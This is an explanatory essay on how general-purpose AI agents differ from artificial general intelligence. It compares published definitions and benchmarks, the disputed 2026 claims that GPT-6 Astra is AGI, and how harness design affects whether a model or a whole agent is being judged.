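# Telling general-purpose AI agents apart from artificial general intelligence by their flexibility across domains

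## What is meant by a general-purpose agent and by AGI

A general-purpose AI agent is a software system that does useful work in many fields, such as programming, bookkeeping or travel planning, without its developers re-engineering it for each one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which tasks count, how well the system must do them and whether it must be able to learn new ones. General-purpose agents are already in commercial use, but people disagree about whether any of them is AGI. When OpenAI released its model Astra on September 3, 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found one researcher who dates its arrival to the first large language models and others who think today's machines still fall short.

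### An agent that works in an office

An agent that a mid-sized firm might use consists of a model and a harness. The model is a large neural network that, on its own, only takes in text and produces more text. The harness is ordinary software that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and control. In this example, the harness provides a shell (a program that runs typed commands on a computer), a web browser and an email account.

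A manager asks an agent to find the supplier invoices the company paid twice last month and request the money back. The harness passes the request to the model along with a description of the tools. The model outputs a command to list the files in the accounts folder, and the harness runs it and returns the list as text. The model then outputs a short program that compares invoice numbers and amounts, which the harness runs, returning eleven matches. Two look doubtful, so the agent checks them on a supplier's website before it writes any emails. The loop ends when the model outputs a report to the manager instead of another command. Without the harness, the same model could only have explained how to look for double payments.

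The next day the same agent compares venues for a staff meeting, and the day after that it repairs a script that renames files. Nobody has altered the model or the harness in between, and that is what makes the agent general-purpose. ("General-purpose AI" is also a legal term, with a definition of its own.)

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe the same construction but call the harness "scaffolding". They also collected seven definitions of an agent from computer science. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig in 1995, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which includes a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that keep contributing to a goal over an extended period, without the behaviour having been specified in advance. The office agent meets both definitions,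 since nobody wrote down the steps for finding double payments.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is also an agent. It learned from professional games and from playing against itself, and it picks each move to raise its chance of winning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put its autonomy at level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, the same level they give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, an Anthropic model that could operate a browser. They put a Waymo self-driving car higher, at level 4, though it does little besides drive. So autonomy does not explain why AlphaGo seems so much narrower than an office agent.

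General-purpose agents and AGI differ in the number of domains they can handle. A domain is a group of tasks that share subject matter, tools and standards of success. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade this generality in six levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | Systems rated at this level |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
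| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo car |
| G.3 | Several domains that call on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task in every domain | None |

The office agent belongs at G.3 or higher. G.5 describes a so far hypothetical system that can do any job people do with their heads, such as auditing the firm, arguing its case in court or designing its next product. The ratings are the two authors' judgements, not test results, and the paper dates from April 2025, so the empty rows at the bottom of the table are weak evidence about the agents of 2026. Applying the word "majority" at G.4 also requires deciding where one domain ends and the next begins, so that the domains can be counted.

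### Why one model can do so many jobs

Language models are more flexible than AlphaGo partly because of their training data. AlphaGo trained on Go and can only output Go moves. A language model's training task, predicting the next word in a text, is just as specific, but the texts cover many subjects. To predict the next line of a tax ruling, a laboratory protocol or a computer program, a model has to learn something about tax, chemistry or code. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued to Musser that the task is special because it requires a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar.

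AlphaGo and the office agent also differ in how people give them goals. AlphaGo's goal is fixed in training, so a developer who wanted it to play chess would have to train it again. A user gives the office agent its goal in a sentence, so anyone who can describe a job can at least ask for it, and the range of possible requests has no obvious limit.

The tools matter as well, because they are themselves general. A shell runs any program on the machine, and where no suitable program exists the model can write one, as it did for the invoices. Browsers and email were built for people, so they reach most of the services that people use. An agent that plays chess badly can download a chess engine and pass on its moves. (Whether that counts as the agent's skill depends on whether one is judging the model or the whole agent.)

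Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it also gains a broader capacity. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared that AGI was already here. One problem for his view is that people who lose their language to brain damage can still be able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. He replies that language models are built differently and do not cleanly separate language from reasoning.

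Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness is unpersuaded. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet; it would have read far less than a person and learned much better. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, has been using Astra and reports that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

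Agüera y Arcas's account seems to explain range correctly, and neither critic really contests it. Bach's complaint is about how much a system must take in before it can do something, which is a separate issue. A model could cover every subject that people have written about at length and still be unable to handle one they haven't.

### Where the words come from

"Strong AI" is the oldest of the terms and the most misleading. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used it for the claim that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things, and used "weak AI" for the more modest view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. Neither term referred to how many jobs a machine could do.

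Searle rejected strong AI with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a set of English rules for matching one string of Chinese symbols to another. People pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. One reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and still not understand it. No test of performance could settle the question, because Searle assumes from the start that the performance is perfect.

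The performance sense came later. In 1997 Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote about "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on future arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. He cared about whether such systems could replace people, and added that they need not be conscious.

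Hardly anyone adopted Gubrud's phrase. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI", and Goertzel asked friends for something less provocative. Shane Legg, a former employee of his, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel (2011) writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He also explains that "strong AI" was unsuitable because it already had a meaning in philosophy and implied that existing systems were weak, even though Deep Blue was strong at chess. He had doubts about "general" too, because no real system will ever be good at everything.

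The term "narrow AI" owes much to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 contrasted it with "strong AI", roughly what Goertzel means by AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote his description of narrow AI as performing "a useful and specific function" that once required human intelligence, at human level or better. Kurzweil also expected narrow AI to become gradually less narrow as developers combined methods and widened the domains.

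Definitions of AGI from Gubrud to Goertzel concern what a system can do. An agent could meet Gubrud's description without having a mind in Searle's sense, and evidence about its flexibility is relevant only to whether it meets that description.

Usage is still loose. TechTarget's *What is narrow AI (weak AI)?* treats "narrow" and "weak" as synonyms and applies them to every modern system, including chatbots. That puts the office agent in the same category as a program that recognises faces, whereas Agüera y Arcas would classify the agent's model as AGI. Two categories are evidently too few, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say, because today's language models are more general than the standard examples of narrow AI and arguably still much narrower than people.

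### Breadth, evenness and adaptation

"Flexibility across domains" runs together properties that can come apart.

An agent's breadth is the number of domains in which it performs at or above a stated level. The definition needs that level because range and skill vary independently. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman only at arithmetic. The first large language models were general but barely articulate.

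Evenness is how consistently an agent succeeds on tasks of the same difficulty, whatever their domain. An agent without it has a jagged profile, meaning it is strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder.

Adaptation is learning to do a task for which neither the agent nor its developers had prepared. The definition includes developers because they can often ensure success in advance by training the model on thousands of examples of whatever the test will contain. Success then results from that preparation, so it isn't evidence that the agent can learn. Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace a similar distinction to the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 separated success at specific tasks from adaptability across environments. Psychologists similarly distinguish crystallized intelligence, or accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, the capacity to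 reason flexibly about problems.

Suppose the firm tests its office agent on twelve kinds of work, using jobs that take a competent clerk about an hour, and counts a domain as covered if the agent gets at least half the jobs right. The agent covers all twelve, so it is broad. But it is uneven, because it succeeds on 95% of the spreadsheet jobs and only 55% of the scheduling jobs, which the clerks find equally easy. The firm then moves to a stock-keeping program written by its own staff, whose commands appear only in its manual. The agent and a new clerk each get the manual and a week of practice with corrections. After the week, the clerk makes few mistakes, but the agent still makes the same ones it made at the start. The agent therefore has breadth but lacks adaptation, at least with the memory that its present harness provides. Conversely, a program that could work out the rules of any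 new card game from a few dozen hands, but do nothing else, would have adaptation within one small domain and no breadth.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's six levels measure only breadth, so an agent could move from G.3 to G.4 while its performance remained as uneven across domains as before.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel see "no sharp break between the narrow and the general" and would drop the scheme of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and they argue that any weighting of the many possible goals and environments is one arbitrary choice among several. This is a good argument against reducing an agent to a single score, but a weaker one against a comparison that reports breadth, evenness and adaptation separately and names the domains it used. A difference of degree can still be large, and Chilson and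 Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure.

Flexibility across domains may be enough on its own to separate general-purpose agents from narrow systems, because the gap in breadth between systems like the office agent and AlphaGo is so wide. It is probably not enough to separate them from AGI. Agents can keep gaining domains, and past some point a longer list of domains is little evidence of whether the agent could cope with the stock-keeping program.

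To judge whether a real agent is AGI, evaluators first choose a definition of AGI and decide whether to examine the model or the whole agent. They then choose the domains, count how many the agent covers, measure how evenly it performs across them, and test whether it can learn something nobody prepared it for. Finally, they compare the results with the thresholds already set in laws, contracts and company policies, and use the results to assess the risk of deploying the agent with particular tools, permissions, users and supervision.

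## Choosing the definition of AGI to compare against

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared that language models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 were already AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classed the same generation of models as "Emerging AGI", the lowest of five levels. Both sides accepted that the models could discuss almost any subject and attempt a wide range of tasks. They disagreed about whether a system that is often wrong counts as general, and more testing would not have settled that.

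The firm with the office agent is in the same position. Even if it tests the agent for months, the answer to "is this AGI?" will still depend on how it defines AGI. Five published definitions differ considerably on what separates a general-purpose agent from AGI.

### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier formulations of AGI and built a grid from them. One dimension is performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. The other is generality, the range of tasks on which the system reaches that standard.

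| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
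| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In the 2023 ratings, chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so their overall rating was Emerging. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches earlier ideas of AGI.

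Comparing an agent with skilled adults sets a harder standard than comparing it with average adults. Most adults can't keep a set of accounts, so an agent could beat the average adult at bookkeeping and still be worse than every professional bookkeeper.

A system in the general column must also manage what Morris and colleagues call metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They require this because no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. Breadth is therefore only part of the gap between the office agent and Competent AGI. Even if the agent matched the median clerk, lawyer and engineer at everything they already do, it would still fall short because it could not learn the stock-keeping program from its manual.

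The grid is unfinished as a test because Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks or fix the share of them that a system must pass. They expect that share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and we still call them generally intelligent. They also write that an evaluator can rule a system out just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because if the pass mark is 90%, a system may fail quite a few ordinary tasks and still qualify.

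The grid works better for sorting other people's definitions. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging and OpenAI's at Exceptional. They place Mustafa Suleyman's, among others, at Competent. He would give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could make $1 million within months. Two people may therefore agree on everything a machine can do but disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they apply the term to different levels.

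### Breadth alone

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel built their six levels of generality, G.0 to G.5, partly on this work, but they left out the percentiles and the requirement to learn. They count the domains in which an agent operates successfully. G.4 requires success in a majority of domains, and G.5 requires it on every cognitive task in every domain.

On this scale, the gap between a general-purpose agent and AGI is a matter of how many domains the agent covers, at least up to G.4. Suppose evaluators agree on a list of 100 domains and the office agent does acceptable work in 60. It is at G.4, one step from the top, even though it still can't learn the stock-keeping program. Adaptation matters only at G.5, because "every cognitive task" must include learning an unfamiliar job. An agent could therefore reach G.4 by adding domains and then fail to reach G.5 because it can't learn unfamiliar jobs,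 which the earlier levels don't test.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed the scale for governance, where breadth matters because a specialised agent may need rules for only one sector, while a general one can carry a fault from one sector into another. Whether G.4 or G.5 counts as AGI hardly matters for governance. The scale is a weak definition of AGI because an evaluator would have to supply the list of domains and define "successfully".

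### Ten cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make that testable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. It scores an AI out of ten points on each of ten broad abilities from the theory, using tests adapted from ones designed for people, and counts a system that scores 100% as AGI.

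| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points on its predecessor but none in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) attribute its zero for storage to developers freezing a model when training ends, so that it learns nothing lasting from use and starts each session afresh. The model can keep a lot of text in view at once, which can serve as memory for an afternoon but is impractical over weeks or months. One storage test checks whether a system applies a user's corrections consistently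 over time, which the office agent failed to do in its week with the stock-keeping program. Retrieval covers accuracy as well as recall. On SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions that models answer without the internet, GPT-5 made something up more than 30% of the time.

Under this definition, general-purpose agents differ from AGI mainly in which abilities they have, and adding domains may not close the gap at all. GPT-5 already had 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Training it on fifty more kinds of paperwork that draw on those three abilities would barely have raised its score.

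Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the ten abilities equally to favour breadth. This doesn't affect what counts as AGI, since 100% requires full marks in every ability, but it strongly affects claims about how close a system is. A system that could store nothing new in long-term memory might still score 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes scoring the coherence of the abilities instead of averaging them. The most severe version of this approach would multiply the ten scores, which would give GPT-5 zero. Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, yet they also write that a whole system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. These views are hard to reconcile, and the second seems nearer the truth for an agent that has to do a whole job.

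Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50% chance that some company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Each ability is worth ten points, so such a model would need more than five points in every one, including storage. He and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but they think storage needs a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models.

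*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which rates families of AGI definitions against a set of criteria, rates the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues highly for its tests and for specifying which people to compare a system with. It finds the definition ambiguous on one point, because Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether a system qualifies if it performs each task only when someone prompts it. It is therefore unclear whether a model that answers every question well but never completes a job on its own would count as AGI.

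The scores are also getting old. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for a model from August 2025, and the agents on sale now may well do better.

### Learning as efficiently as a person

ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs benchmarks made of unfamiliar puzzles, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. This definition follows Chollet's account of intelligence as skill acquisition.

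Under this definition, a general-purpose agent differs from AGI in its ability to adapt, and breadth matters only as the range of things the system could learn. An agent that could already do every office job but needed ten thousand examples to learn one more would not be AGI. An agent that started out knowing very little would qualify if it could learn bookkeeping, or any other job, in the time a trainee takes.

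ARC Prize's current test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent in a small game with no instructions and records whether it can work out the rules and the goal, and in how many moves. The "any skill" in ARC Prize's definition also includes running a meeting, reading a contract and calming an angry customer, none of which resembles a closed game with fixed rules. Although a poor score would be good evidence that a system is not AGI under this definition, a perfect score would leave most of the definition untested.

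### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system must be capable across many kinds of work and able to do that work without a person directing every step. One can add a required level of performance, since "outperform" is stronger than "match". Under this definition, the gap between general-purpose agents and AGI is partly one of breadth, but an agent could cover enough kinds of work and still fall short because its work isn't good enough or it needs supervision.

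Morris and colleagues like that the definition focuses on what a system can do and offers a way to measure it. But they object that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear market price. They also object that a system produces economic value only when somebody deploys it. They would instead count what a system could do if it were deployed, because a capable system legally barred from hospitals might otherwise seem to fall short for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

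Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, has a different objection. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), she argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If so, the definition's threshold will move away as agents approach it. For example, if agents make bookkeeping nearly free, it will account for less of the economy's value, and "most economically valuable work" will shift towards whatever agents still do badly. An evaluator can avoid this by using a fixed list of occupations and their wages from a particular year, but the charter does not.

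OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. The definition can't be tested without answers to those questions.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that human-level intelligence is already here. Part of the case for such a view is that no human is good at everything, as Morris and colleagues concede. We still call a historian who can't do algebra intelligent, so it seems unfair to hold a machine to a standard that each of us would fail.

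Todd disagrees in *Do we already have AGI?*. He accepts that calling a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI would highlight how much more general it is than earlier AI. But he thinks it would confuse people, because most of them use the term for an AI that is more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and today's systems are superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. To those who say the models are good enough and lack only the right software around them, Todd replies that building that software is a large part of the problem, and that we do not have AGI until somebody has built it.

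The comparison with the historian is weaker than it first appears. She can't do algebra today, but she could take a course. People's gaps are mostly things they haven't learned yet, whereas GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage reflected a gap in its ability to learn. If later models have closed that gap, the argument that AGI is already here is much stronger.

Yann LeCun and his co-authors object to the term for a different reason. They argue that human intelligence is itself specialised, so a machine that matched it would not be general. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has answered that LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe what a universal agent would look like. Marcus Hutter defined one, called AIXI, that can learn any pattern a computer could produce and makes the best possible decision in any environment a computer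 could simulate. AIXI exists only as mathematics because no computer can carry out the calculation.

LeCun is surely right that people are nothing like AIXI, but none of the five definitions requires them to be. Four compare AI with people directly, and the G scale does so through its list of human cognitive tasks. If people are specialists of a sort, AGI is a machine with the same wide speciality, and "general" slightly overstates its range. LeCun's objection does count against anyone who treats the human level as a natural limit or as complete generality. Musser quotes Goertzel, one of the term's champions, calling that level "an arbitrary point". Todd gives a practical reason for choosing it anyway. An AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, as other technologies do, and he thinks it is worth distinguishing from an AI that can do everything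 people can.

Others hold that AGI has no usable definition. Johnson says there is no "sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" for judging a claim. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", although OpenAI's charter defines it. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made the milder claim to Information Age that there will probably never be a single test, because the G stands for "general".

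The critics are right that no definition of AGI is generally accepted, but a definition can be usable without that. The ten-ability definition lists what to test and sets the score that counts as AGI, so two evaluators who applied it to the same model should get similar results. They would learn only whether the model meets that definition, which is less than some people want to know but still useful. Johnson argues that since no stable definition exists, she does not believe OpenAI's latest model is AGI. Her conclusion goes a little beyond her premise, because without a stable definition nobody could tell whether the model is AGI.

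### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

The argument over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is an example of people claiming AGI before defining it. At the launch on September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that when reporters pressed Brockman, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, and added that he personally thought it did. OpenAI's written launch material makes no such claim. On September 6, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra, posted that "AGI has arrived".

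The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which appeared four days later, notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game to recent benchmarks. It found that no test is generally accepted and that much of the evidence is missing or comes from other systems. It had only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must produce something its designers can't account for. Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced a proposed proof of a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced it,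 and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The society argues that the combined abilities of several systems are not evidence of what one of them can do.

Set against the five definitions, the public evidence in early October 2026 gives the following results.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Undecided | An agreed set of tasks, with scores for skilled adults and a pass mark |
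| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, G.0 to G.5 | At least G.3, and G.4 is plausible | A list of domains and a count |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, ten abilities | Unknown | Any score for Astra, above all for long-term memory storage |
| ARC Prize, learning efficiency | Strong evidence in one kind of task | Learning outside closed games |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | A comparison with workers across most of the economy |

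The case that Astra is AGI is strongest under ARC Prize's definition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. With the second, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the benchmark's games, unlike the world, are closed and predictable.

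The case is weaker under OpenAI's own definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The company reports that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and scored 59.3% on the professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam. On AutomationBench, where a model has to automate a workflow with many steps, it scored 41.4%, more than double the 18.1% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is fast progress, but 41.4% does not look like outperforming people unless people would score even lower on the same workflows. Checking this would require human scores, and the result would still apply only to office work done on a screen, which is a fraction of the economy.

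Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks in all ten abilities. None of the launch results the AGI Society lists measures whether Astra remembers what a user taught it a month earlier. Astra therefore seems unlikely to score 100%, though a total well above GPT-5's would not be surprising.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, answered Huang on the day of his post, using a list of ten demanding tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two had agreed that completing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports Marcus's estimate that Astra might complete one or two. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, replies that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI,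 and that Marcus had already helped to write another definition (the one in Hendrycks). Forrester has its own definition of "competent AGI" and finds that Astra meets it.

Forrester is right that passing eight such tasks would be impressive evidence for a system, but failing them is evidence against it only where ordinary people would succeed. An earlier list of Marcus's included writing a 10,000-line program without a single bug, which very few people could do. Walsh offers a better challenge, saying he would be amazed if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. If he is right that it can't, the rule that Morris and colleagues give excludes Astra, although one or two such failures might not matter under a pass mark of 90%.

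The doubts have continued. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published after OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reports that independent researchers have warned that Astra's record scores are due in good part to heavy prompt optimisation.

The date of AGI's arrival, September 2026, seems hardest to defend. Under Agüera y Arcas's definition, a system that can attempt almost anything one asks of it in words, AGI arrived years before Astra. The evidence that Astra meets stricter definitions is incomplete. Of the five definitions, only ARC Prize's gives much reason to date AGI to September 2026, and ARC Prize has declined to do so.

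### Making the choice

An evaluator should choose a definition before seeing any results. Musser describes how the field used to redraw the boundary after each advance, in chess, Go or conversation, to keep machines outside it, and how the AI companies are now trying to remove it altogether. An evaluator who chooses the definition afterwards can do either without noticing.

The choice of definition depends on the purpose of the comparison. An economist who wants to know how many jobs are at risk needs something like OpenAI's definition, with the occupations and wages fixed in advance. A firm whose software changes every month has more reason to use a definition based on learning efficiency, and a researcher who wants to know why a system falls short will learn most from the ten-ability profile. If a contract or law contains its own definition of AGI, the evaluator has to use it, even if it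 is a poor one.

Competent AGI is probably the best default definition for the general question of whether an agent is AGI. It covers breadth, level of performance and the ability to learn, and it is close to what people have usually meant by the term. Its drawback is that the evaluator must choose the tasks and the pass mark. Some of the tasks should be secret, to make it harder for developers to train for the test. For example, the article *how to test for artificial general intelligence* describes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge can design any experience and reveals it to neither the AI nor the human subject beforehand.

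The pass mark also needs care. Suppose the firm draws up 100 tasks for its office agent and sets the mark at 90. Ninety of the tasks are ordinary office and professional work, and the other ten require learning an unfamiliar program from its manual. An agent that does all the ordinary work at the level of a median professional but learns none of the programs scores 90 and passes. Morris and colleagues leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory at a given level. This example suggests they should be. The firm could require the agent to pass at least nine of the ten learning tasks as well as 90 of the 100 overall, which would fail an agent that had only breadth.

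## Deciding whether the model or the whole agent is being judged

Suppose the office agent takes the firm's 100 tasks and learns only one of the ten unfamiliar programs. A developer then adds a notes file to the harness. The agent writes every correction in the file and rereads it before each day's work, and on a second attempt it learns nine of the ten programs and passes. The model is unchanged and still retains nothing overnight, but the agent now keeps the corrections in its file, so whether the system can learn depends on whether the model or the whole agent is being judged.

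Evaluators therefore need to decide what they are judging before they run any test. Otherwise, they can credit the model with what the notes file made possible, or dismiss a capable agent because its model has no memory. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) measure the model and harness together because a model rarely acts alone. This is a sensible default, but it does not show who supplied the skill. Lehmann and Vahdati write that if an engineer has to rework the harness for every new task, the engineer's understanding is what improves, and it is "transferred into the system by hand".

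### General parts and parts written for one environment

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) divides an agent into the model, the scaffolding that stays the same everywhere, and the scaffolding designed for a particular environment. An environment is whatever the agent acts in, such as a game, a command line or a firm's software. The office agent's shell, browser, email account and notes file are general, because they stay the same whether it is comparing invoices or venues. A script that turned the stock-keeping program's screens into tables would be specific to that program.

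An agent can depend heavily on its harness and still be general. But harness parts written for a specific environment weaken the evidence of generality, because a person had to understand that environment before writing them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar games, gives an example. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses from only three of the games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

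Some harnesses are hard to classify. ARC Prize reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that it measured the model at 30.16% in its own harness. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, claims that the same model cleared every level with little more than a loop, a shell and file search. Those tools are general, but the program that runs the loop also gives the model a small amount of human help. Someone who knew the format of the games wrote it to draw the game's grid of numbers as text, save the latest board to one file and append it to another.

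Who wrote the specific part, and when, usually settles such cases. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets a model execute its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program for navigation, then one each for the combat rules and the moving patrols, and a script to compare its predictions with what happened. Because Astra wrote these during the game, they are evidence that the agent can adapt. If an engineer had supplied the same files beforehand, they would reflect the engineer's ability instead. ARC Prize still treats the PRO-LONG scores as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

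### Astra in two harnesses

The two scores for Astra in the previous section, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same model playing the same non-public games, but with harnesses that differed in what they preserved from one move to the next. The score gives credit for completing levels, and more credit for doing so in few moves.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and shortens long conversations by replacing older material with a summary, a process called compaction. As ARC Prize describes them, both differences concern memory, and neither gives the model knowledge of the games.

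ARC Prize ran each harness at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost to nearest $100, Standard | Cost to nearest $100, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
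| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter results suggest that much of Astra's reasoning in the Standard harness was making up for lost memory, though scores so close to 100% leave little room for more effort to raise them. From the Standard results alone, Astra would seem to need that reasoning to cope with an unfamiliar game.

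The adapter also cost less at every setting. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Oddly, in the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. ARC Prize's policy is to run each evaluation only once, so small differences between rows mean little, but chance seems unlikely to explain an 18-point difference.

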